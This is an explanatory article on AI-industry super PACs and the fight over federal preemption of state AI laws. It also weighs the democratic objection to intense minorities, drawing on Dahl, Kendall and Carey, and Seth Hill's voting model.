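# AI industry super PACs and the democratic objection to intense minorities

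## What are AI super PACs, and what are they fighting over?

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Since 2025, people with a stake in AI have built several to influence which candidates will write the country's AI laws. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It supports candidates who favor light rules that are the same in every state. Its chief opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favor stronger rules. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. By the end of June 2026, the two networks had raised more than $200 million by their own count, according to CNBC's *What AI companies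 want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

### Super PACs, campaigns and nonprofits

Super PACs exist because of two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on corporations and unions paying for independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that the spender does not coordinate with any campaign. The five justices in the majority treated such spending as political speech. They reasoned that the government may limit gifts to politicians to prevent corruption, but that spending nobody arranged with the candidate lacks the exchange of favors that makes a gift corrupt. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a committee that does nothing else, and it struck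 down the $5,000 annual cap on those donations. Both rulings still stand, but critics have disputed ever since that independent spending cannot corrupt, because a politician can feel grateful for an advertising campaign she had no part in.

A candidate's own campaign faces much tighter limits. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and the same again for the general election, and a corporation could give nothing. But the campaign controls its own message, and broadcasters have to sell it airtime at their lowest rate, while a super PAC pays whatever the station charges. A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law.

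Donors who would rather stay out of those reports can give to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy group that can lobby and run issue ads freely, can do some election work as long as that is not its main purpose, and generally does not have to disclose its donors. The Texas Tribune noted that Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, does not have to name its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it. Such groups can still appear in federal election records. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* page lists the group as a filer of "electioneering communications", broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election. Leading the Future also has an advocacy offshoot, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its job as running issue ads for federal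 rather than state regulation while the super PAC concentrated on the midterm races.

Much of the AI money has gone into primaries, the elections in which a party chooses its nominee. Only about one in five eligible voters takes part in a midterm primary, so a few thousand votes can settle the result. Voters can't choose by party because the candidates all belong to the same one, and many of the names are new to them. Advertising can therefore influence voters more than it can in November. Where a district leans heavily to one party, the primary winner also nearly always takes the seat. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that AI and tech groups put more than $29 million into a single primary in New York's 12th congressional district, a Democratic stronghold in Manhattan. In Texas, American Mission, one of Leading the Future's super PACs, looked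 for seats that the incumbent was giving up. It paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting Chris Gober in his Republican primary.

### The RAISE Act and the "patchwork"

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. States have passed their own laws, and the one most closely tied to the super PACs is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It applies to large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. These developers must publish information about their safeguards against severe harm and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million.

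New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the penalties, which brought the law closer to one California had adopted a few months earlier. Leading the Future supports the final RAISE Act. But it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who helped lead the bill and then ran in the Manhattan primary, and CNBC attributed the spending largely to his push for the stronger version.

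Opponents of laws of this kind argue that companies could face fifty different sets of rules. An early ad against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Companies would have to track every legislature's definitions and deadlines, and the industry argues that the delay would give China an advantage. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) counted well over a thousand AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 alone. That figure overstates the burden, since bills have no force unless they pass, and New York has moved toward California's rules on frontier safety. But it does show how many places a company now has to watch.

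Defenders of state laws answer that Congress is gridlocked and that states can act sooner and fit the rules to their own needs. They also point out that a state that gives up its law gets something in return only if Congress writes a good federal law.

Much depends on the form preemption takes. Preemption is a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, and under the Constitution a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to demand more. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, calls "preempting with nothing" and says members of both parties reject. *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Daily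 Signal, described preemption as a bargain in which Congress owes more protection the more it takes away from the states.

### Federal attempts at preemption, 2025 to 2026

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws offered very little in exchange. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language in November, and congressional leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. That also failed, according to Jones (2026) in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI.

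President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband grant program. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out the next week. The order did little to slow the states overall. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

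Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement built around giving people notice, which in EPIC's view dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but federal pressure doesn't fully explain it, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, before the order existed.

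In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026). The National Governors Association's *In Summary* counts seven areas in the recommendations, from intellectual property to workforce training. They ask Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The opening section, on children, covers parental controls over privacy and screen time, and age checks on AI platforms. The administration hoped to trade federal online-safety rules for preemption of state AI laws, but had not reached a deal by July. Even some who want both dislike the trade. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wants Congress to preempt state AI laws but argues that child-safety bills should pass or fail on their own merits.

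On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that existing federal law displaces state law even though Congress never explicitly said so. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

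The most substantial proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, in June 2026, set out federal duties for frontier developers. It would also have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, more than 200 state legislators had written to Congress demanding that the sponsors remove the preemption. The signatories came from both parties, with 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

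The sponsors narrowed the text and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. In return, states could not place new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the substance of the RAISE Act. States would keep their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and their generally applicable law. According to Capitol Releases, the changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any channel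 for whistleblowers.

The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats majorities in both the House and the Senate. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This is a large concession. In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, had presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. A floor would set a minimum level of protection but still let state laws differ above it.

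As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sums up the year's main attempts to override them as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats plan many AI bills, but Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and can veto the bills, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Lawmakers could also add AI provisions to bills that have to pass every year, a possibility an analyst raised in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report.

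### The two camps

The light-regulation camp consists of Leading the Future and its allies. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, says it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" for AI and denies that it opposes state laws as such. The safeguards camp, Public First and its allies, wants to preserve the states' authority, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and make developers of advanced AI tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Yet Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, accepts that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Both camps support some guardrails and want to protect children online. Their stated disagreement is over how strong a national standard must be before states should give way to it, and who should make the rules until there is one. The gap is wider in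 practice, as the $8 million spent against Bores indicates.

Both camps are also small. A few investors and executives supplied most of Leading the Future's money. The safety advocates on the other side, people and groups who press for AI rules because they fear severe harm from advanced AI, are few compared with the electorate whose laws they hope to shape. Critics of the safety advocates have long objected that a handful of intensely worried people should not steer policy for everyone else. If a small group's strong concern is a suspect basis for policy, does the same objection apply to a second small group, with more money, that organizes against the first?

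## What is the objection to intense minorities, and how strong is it?

An intense minority is a group smaller than the majority that cares much more about an issue than the majority does. Intensity means how much a person cares about one policy relative to other political considerations. Someone who would switch parties over AI rules has an intense preference. Someone who gives a pollster an opinion on AI and then votes on the price of groceries does not. Applied to safety advocates, the intensity objection has four steps:

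1. Most citizens have weak views on AI risk, or rank it low among their concerns.
2. A small group that cares greatly about AI risk gains influence over policy beyond its numbers.
3. Influence over policy should follow equal votes, not intensity or resources.
4. So the small group's extra influence lacks democratic warrant.

Polls and political records can test premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is a principle, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. It also rules out two things, caring more and having more money, and a person might object to only one of them.

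The objection doesn't depend on whether advanced AI is dangerous, so showing that the risk is real doesn't answer it. A group could be right about the danger and still have more say than its numbers entitle it to.

### Who has made the objection

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the clearest academic statement of the objection. It criticized the study of human extinction and global catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp were then working at two university centers devoted to that study, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge. They argued that the field's dominant approach rests on three uncommon beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming something posthuman, that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future can outweigh effects on people alive now. They wrote that it is undemocratic to tie a subject that affects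 everyone to a "niche belief system championed mainly by an unrepresentative, powerful minority."

They used the political theorist Hélène Landemore's test of an elite. A group is an elite if a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce it and if it has been given the power to make decisions. Their evidence that the group is unrepresentative is fairly good. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories to which the field's ethics belongs, and 90% of respondents to a 2007 survey of transhumanists were men. As evidence of power they pointed mostly to money, including $196 million in AI-risk grants by the end of 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But a research grant is not the same as the power to make decisions. They were also criticizing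 a field of study rather than a lobby for AI laws, and they conceded that an unrepresentative belief may be true. They wanted a more diverse field and more public deliberation. A later version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), added that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

In November 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a halt to development. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and concluded that the network was "top down" rather than grassroots. Marc Andreessen, whose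 venture capital firm is a main funder of Leading the Future, has called such efforts propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

There is much better evidence that safety donors spent heavily than that they manufactured public opinion. Sacks compared polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of the influence of a few American foundations. If donors had created the public's fears, those fears would presumably match their own. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among the public's AI concerns. Sacks' claim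 also fits badly with premise 1, because safety advocates would no longer be a minority if the money had persuaded most Americans.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of the early money and talent in AI safety. In September 2026 the Trump administration made the movement a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to strong-arm the military, and his undersecretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous" (Forlini 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The movement is not representative of the country. In a 2024 survey of its members, about 69% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, and their average age was 32. But safety advocates and effective altruists only partly overlap, and Forlini also cites a poll in which most Americans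 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

Some critics share the suspicion of a small, odd, well-funded group but not the faith in majorities. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that hands drone safety to highly paid bloggers who worry about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs, while nobody pays aviation engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets. The people Greenwood would put in charge are also few and unelected, so the complaint is that the government listens to the wrong minority. This supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

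Other critics make the charge against the industry as much as against its opponents. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, argues that once-fringe beliefs about superintelligence are now treated as settled fact, and her leading example is SpaceX's pitch to investors. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight, get "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

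### What safety advocates concede, and what they answer

Some of the best evidence for premise 2 comes from sources friendly to the advocates. Transformer, in an article urging the movement to broaden its base, said that AI safety work had "excluded the public by design" and proceeded through private talks among researchers, executives and policymakers. For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. The spending produced trained people who found jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, told the paper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". His group has since tried to close the gap by paying for publicity, including sponsoring an episode of the science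 show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

Some people on the safety side don't want a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a commentator interviewed by Transformer, thinks the advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears that a popular coalition would fill up with other causes and drop extinction risk. This view is close to an open rejection of premise 3, since it requires people to accept that a better-informed few should keep the lead. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, saw that this is difficult because outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust a group's stated motives when those motives keep leading it to act as it would if it wanted power.

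The advocates have two main answers. Adelstein argued that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious is no argument against the risk. He is right, but his reply doesn't answer the intensity objection, which is about who should have influence. The other answer is that somebody has to notice a danger first. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) gives the examples of Clair Patterson, a scientist who built a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and the atmospheric chemists who discovered that the ozone layer was thinning. Each began as what the paper calls a committed minority, and it places the AI safety community in the same class. The comparison supports a right to be heard early but not a right to prevail, because Patterson still had to persuade scientific societies and governments that had no stake in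 his being right. It also assumes that the AI warnings will turn out to be as well founded as the warnings about lead.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) replied to the 2026 attacks by looking at who was spreading them. He grants that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism, but he argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the criticism for their own reasons. Those motives can explain why the objection spread so quickly, but they have no bearing on whether its premises are true.

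### Dahl's problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl set out the problem of intense minorities in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), mainly in its fourth chapter. He saw a "crucial problem" where a minority prefers its alternative much more passionately than the majority prefers the opposite one (quoted in Hill, *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, 2022).

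Suppose 51 people slightly prefer a policy that would make the other 49 desperate. Majority rule gives the 51 their way, just as it would if they were the desperate ones and the 49 only mildly disagreed. Many people feel that something has gone wrong in the first case, and Dahl doubted that anyone would defend majority rule for every situation. He also saw the problem as a practical one, and attributed the American Civil War to intense preferences over the western lands.

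To solve the problem, a constitution would have to let a minority stop a majority only when the minority cares much more about the issue. This is hard because constitutions assign votes and vetoes by number, office or place, none of which varies with how strongly people feel. A two-thirds requirement gives a veto to any group larger than a third, including one that barely cares. Equal representation in the Senate helps people in small states however they feel, and does nothing for a passionate minority spread evenly across the country. Judges can strike down a law, but they can't measure passion. Asking people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate.

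Dahl examined the Senate and judicial review and found that neither solved the intensity problem, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old graduate-student notes that cite the book by page. He concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve it. He thought minorities are protected by broad agreement on basic values, which rules out the most threatening policies before anyone votes on them.

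This helps a critic of safety advocates less than it might seem to, because if no rule can reliably give intensity its due, no rule can reliably screen it out either. Any working democracy will then contain groups whose effort wins them more than their share. Dahl thought the United States was such a democracy. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, recounts Dahl's distinction between dictatorship, or government by a minority, and actual democracy, or government by "minorities" that bargain with one another while most people pay little attention. On that account, it is normal in a democracy for a small group to have unusual influence over AI policy.

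Dahl's critics charged that he excused a system in which elites rule and most people stay passive by calling it a democracy. Krouse largely agreed. In his reading, Dahl turned his description of American democracy into a standard for how democracy should work, and later moved toward wanting wider participation. Premise 3 rests on the same worry, that a group's influence may be normal and still be more than its members deserve as equal citizens.

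### The tired architect

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, replied to Dahl with the example of two couples at a dinner party deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four have mild preferences among bridge, a film, chamber music and conversation. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is exhausted after working all afternoon to chamber music and very much wants to sit and talk. Some theorists, they wrote, think Mr. Smith should clearly have his way, because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

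Kendall and Carey wrote that they hoped to have distanced themselves from the view that intense preferences should get a "green light" merely for being intense. Intensity mattered to them because a group that badly wants something may stop cooperating if it loses, so a government that ignores intensity can defeat its own purposes. They thought the most a political system can do is give each side an accurate idea of how the others will react. By that standard they gave the American system an A+ for the years before the Civil War, because senators such as John C. Calhoun had made the danger of disunion unmistakable. The standard is narrow, since a system can meet it by giving people fair warning of a civil war it fails to prevent.

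They also doubted that ordinary voters could weigh the intensity of one another's preferences when voting. They thought legislators could do this better because legislators spend their days with constituents, lobbyists and each other. They pictured the process as something like a trial, in which people who want change and people who resist it make their case to a "jury" of citizens with no stake in the matter.

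The jury is a useful way to think about AI policy because it gives the indifferent majority of premise 1 a role. People who don't care much about an issue may judge it more fairly than those who do. On this view, safety advocates are entitled to a hearing and may speak as passionately as they like. The objection becomes serious if they can reach the jury and other people can't, or if they can settle the matter with officials before the jury hears of it. The closed-door habits that Transformer described are a problem by Kendall and Carey's standard as well as by the majority's.

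### Hill's model

Seth Hill, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, concluded that politicians who want only votes would sometimes side with a minority, even when they know exactly what the majority prefers.

In Hill's model, two candidates compete for three voters over a choice between two policies. Voters 1 and 2 want one policy and voter 3 wants the other. Everyone knows which policy each voter wants, but only the voter knows how much she cares. Getting the policy she wants is worth 1 to a voter who cares mildly and some number above 2 to a voter who cares intensely. Not getting it is worth 0 to either kind of voter.

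First, each voter decides whether to take some political action that takes time or money, such as volunteering, attending meetings or donating. The candidates see those actions, infer what they can about how intensely each voter cares, and announce their policies. Then everyone votes, based partly on the policies and partly on a random element that represents all other influences, such as the economy or a candidate's past.

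Suppose that voters 1 and 2 value their policy at 1 each, that voter 3 values the opposite policy at 3, and that the candidates have somehow learned this. Suppose also that the random element is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10, the range Hill uses in his numerical example. If one candidate backs the minority and the other backs the majority, voter 3 will support the minority's candidate unless the random element falls below −3, so the chance of her support is 13 in 20, or 65%. Voters 1 and 2 will support that candidate only if the random element favors the candidate by at least one point, a chance of 9 in 20, or 45%.

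| Voter | Policy preferred | Value of getting it | Chance of voting for the candidate who backs the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority's | 1 | 45% |
| 2 | Majority's | 1 | 45% |
| 3 | Minority's | 3 | 65% |

The chances add up to 1.55 expected votes for the candidate who backs the minority and 1.45 for her opponent. She also has about a 52% chance of winning at least two of the three votes. Her opponent has the same incentive, so both candidates end up backing the minority, and neither offers voters 1 and 2 the policy they prefer. The minority's policy also produces more total benefit, 3 compared with 2. If voter 3 valued it at only 1.5, both candidates would side with the majority, because under Hill's rule the minority prevails only when its intensity at least matches the majority's combined intensity.

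The result depends on the random element, because if voters 1 and 2 always voted on this one policy, the candidate who backed the minority would lose two to one. She can risk offending them because their mild preference seldom decides their vote. An intense minority therefore has power over vote-seeking politicians largely because the majority usually votes on other things. The majority could end that power by caring more about the policy.

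In reality the candidates can't see intensity, and a voter who cares mildly has every reason to claim that she cares a lot. Voters therefore have to use a costly signal, an action whose cost makes it credible evidence of how much they care. A mild voter values the policy at 1 and wouldn't find an action worthwhile if it cost 1 or more, so taking such an action will distinguish voter 3 from a mild voter.

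Hill found several stable patterns of behavior. In one, only a minority voter with an intense preference acts, and the majority stays home even when it cares. This pattern can last only if people believe that any given voter has less than about a 30% chance of having an intense preference. In another, every intense voter on either side acts, and the candidates back the minority only if voter 3, the minority voter, acts and neither of the others does. Acting can be less of a burden in this pattern than in the first. In Hill's example, an intense voter values the policy at 6, each voter has a 25% chance of being intense, and the burden of acting is about 0.56. An intense voter 3 has a 56% chance that both opponents are mild, so her expected benefit is about 3.4 and her net gain about 2.8. In a further pattern, part of the majority never acts, however much it cares, and relies on the rest.

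These costs can erase the minority's advantage of 3 over 2. If voter 3 has to spend 1 to prove how much she cares, her net benefit falls to 2, the same as the majority would have gained by getting its way. Hill proved that when intense voters on both sides act, costly action raises the expected welfare of the whole electorate only if an intense voter values the policy more than five times as much as a mild one does. At three times, the electorate as a whole would do better if nobody could signal. The majority loses at any ratio, because its members sometimes pay for signals of their own and sometimes lose a policy they would otherwise have had. Hill notes that a majority able to ban costly political action would want to do so.

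The model poses a problem for premise 3, which assumes that equal votes conflict with influence that follows intensity. Each of Hill's voters has one vote and nobody bribes anyone, yet policy still moves toward what the person who cares most wants. Ruling out such influence would require votes to count equally on each separate issue, as in a referendum, and elections for representatives don't offer that.

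### Criticism of the model

Hill developed the argument into a book, *Frustrated Majorities*. In a review of the same title, Goidel, Davis and Gaddie (2023) found the model well built but doubted how widely it applies. Hill assumes that candidates know what voters want but have to guess how much they care. The reviewers thought the opposite might be nearer the truth. Politicians can see who writes, calls and donates, but research has found that they often misjudge what their constituents think, perhaps because they infer it from the same active people. If so, a politician who backs an intense minority may believe that she is following the majority. The reviewers thought this would undermine the conclusion that frustrated majorities are little threat to democracy.

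The reviewers also pointed to issues on which there is no majority opinion, or no meaningful opinion at all. AI may be one of them. Many voters have never had to choose between a federal ceiling and a federal floor for state AI laws, and a politician can't weigh a mild preference that doesn't yet exist. The reviewers added that Hill doesn't clearly separate intensity from salience, which is how high an issue ranks in voters' minds when they vote. For example, a voter can feel strongly about abortion but still vote based on the economy.

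Their hardest question was whether a campaign contribution is equal to an email, and what to conclude about people who can't do either. Hill had partly anticipated this in his 2022 article. In his model, the burden on the individual is what matters, so a $1,000 donation from a billionaire reveals much less than the same donation from someone living paycheck to paycheck, and the rich have to do more to prove the same intensity. This works only if politicians discount donations for the donor's wealth, but a candidate who needs $1,000 for advertising can spend either donor's check. Whether large donations measure intensity is an empirical question, but even a perfect discount wouldn't help a person with two jobs and no savings, who may care enormously and send no signal that a candidate would notice.

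Hill defended the core result in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review*. He wrote that even when candidates know every voter's position and intensity, they will sometimes side with a sufficiently intense minority, so the result doesn't depend on hidden information. The worked case supports this, since it gives the candidates full information. He agreed that politicians who infer opinions from activity deserve further study. He also said that he doesn't necessarily think frustrated majorities are good, and that harm to bystanders, as when a protest turns violent, would reduce any gain in welfare. He did not answer the question about people who can't pay.

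### The strongest premise

Leaving industry money aside, Premise 2 is the strongest of the four. Hostile and sympathetic critics agree that a small network of donors and specialists gained access to government that few groups its size have, and Hill's model explains why politicians seeking votes would listen to such people even without donations. But the weakening of the RAISE Act shows that a group can have influence out of proportion to its numbers and still be far from in control.

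Premise 1 is less secure because it combines two claims, that most people rank AI risk low and that their views on it are weak. The first is better supported than the second. A weak view also need not be an opposing view. In Dahl's problem and Hill's model, the minority wants the opposite of what the majority wants. But if most citizens mildly favor stronger AI rules, safety advocates who win those rules have not thwarted the majority. The objection would then have to be about priorities, for instance that legislators spent their time on extinction when the public wanted them to deal with jobs.

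The conclusion depends mostly on premise 3, and only half of that premise holds up well. Dahl, Kendall and Carey, and Hill all give reasons for a government to consider how much people care, although none of them thinks that caring entitles anyone to win. The case against resources is stronger, because money lets some people be heard at little sacrifice while others can't afford to be heard at all. If a volunteer who isn't rich spends her weekends phoning legislators about AI because she cares intensely about it, it is hard to say what she has taken from anyone else. The objection has more force against a donor who pays a hundred people to make those calls.

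## How does Leading the Future work, and what did it copy from the crypto industry?

The people who set up Leading the Future copied a campaign that a few cryptocurrency companies paid for in the 2024 elections, one of the largest any industry had run. The crypto companies worked through Fairshake, a super PAC with a sister committee for each party, Protect Progress for Democrats and Defend American Jobs for Republicans. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, Ripple, a payments company, and Andreessen Horowitz, a major crypto investor, each gave more than $40 million. On election day CNBC put the whole operation at $245 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Coinbase and Ripple, and the industry wanted Congress to pass lighter rules written for crypto.

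Fairshake's main target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, and Brown lost by less than four points. Nobody can show that the money decided the race, because Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day. Still, other politicians could conclude from Brown's defeat that opposing the industry was risky.

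Fairshake is usually credited with 53 winners among the 58 candidates it supported, or 91%. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* likewise reported that it won almost all of its races. That record is less impressive than it sounds because many of those candidates were likely to win anyway. A group that backs only favorites can have a similar record without changing the result of any race.

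### Fairshake's method

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the model as building up a huge fund, then using it to punish opponents and to help allies in both parties. In practice it had four parts:

1. Raise a large fund early and announce it. Fairshake made $78 million public in December 2023, almost eleven months before the election.
2. Support likely winners in both parties. While Defend American Jobs was working to defeat one Democratic senator in Ohio, Protect Progress spent about $10 million each on the Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan and Arizona.
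3. Attack a few opponents heavily. Besides Brown, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who came third in her primary.
4. Run ads that seldom mention the industry. The ads against Porter accused her of taking money from executives in banking, drugs and oil.

The method suits an issue that few people vote on. In Seth Hill's model, an intense minority has power because the majority usually votes on other concerns. Fairshake's ads addressed those other concerns. An ad about a candidate's character can influence voters who have never thought about crypto, and the candidate still knows who paid for it.

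### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, and went public eleven days later. Fortune (2025) reported a $100 million network that would support friendly candidates of both parties in state and federal races, and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. The same day, Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, noted the network's resemblance to Fairshake.

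Most of the $100 million had not reached the super PAC by the time of the announcement. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for 2025, lists only two earlier contributions. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million, which the filing divides equally between the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave their $25 million on September 12.

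Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported when the filing came out in April. Articles from before then therefore credit each of them with half of what he has now given. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that the technology writer Molly White built from FEC records, lists these outside donors to the network's super PACs:

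| Donor | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | 33.0% |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | 33.0% |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | 16.5% |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | 16.5% |
| Ron Conway, technology investor | $500,000 | 0.7% |
| Joe Lonsdale's investment company | $250,000 | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | 0.1% |

Four people gave $75 million of the $75.85 million, or about 99%. The tracker shows a total of $80.8 million, but it appears to count a $5 million transfer within the network twice. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC received no donations in the third quarter of 2026, as the election approached.

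The network's own fundraising totals have been much larger than those in the filings. It claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but NOTUS noted that the lead super PAC had reported $50.3 million. Some of the difference was probably in the nonprofit, Build American AI, because the network said it had $70 million in cash at that point and its three federal super PACs held only about $50 million. Pledges may explain much of the rest, since Leading the Future was expecting another $25 million from the Brockmans and the second gift from Andreessen and Horowitz.

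The Brockmans did not make their second gift. In June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" for them, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had declared that no outside political group represented its views. Brockman had said he gave in a personal capacity.

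Critics doubt that OpenAI and the super PAC are so separate. Maio's *The Shell Game*, a personal blog post, points to Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive who helped create Fairshake and sits on Coinbase's board. Lehane could have brought the crypto industry's methods to OpenAI's leaders, but his career doesn't show that OpenAI directs Leading the Future, and the filings list no contribution from the company.

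### One network, two parties

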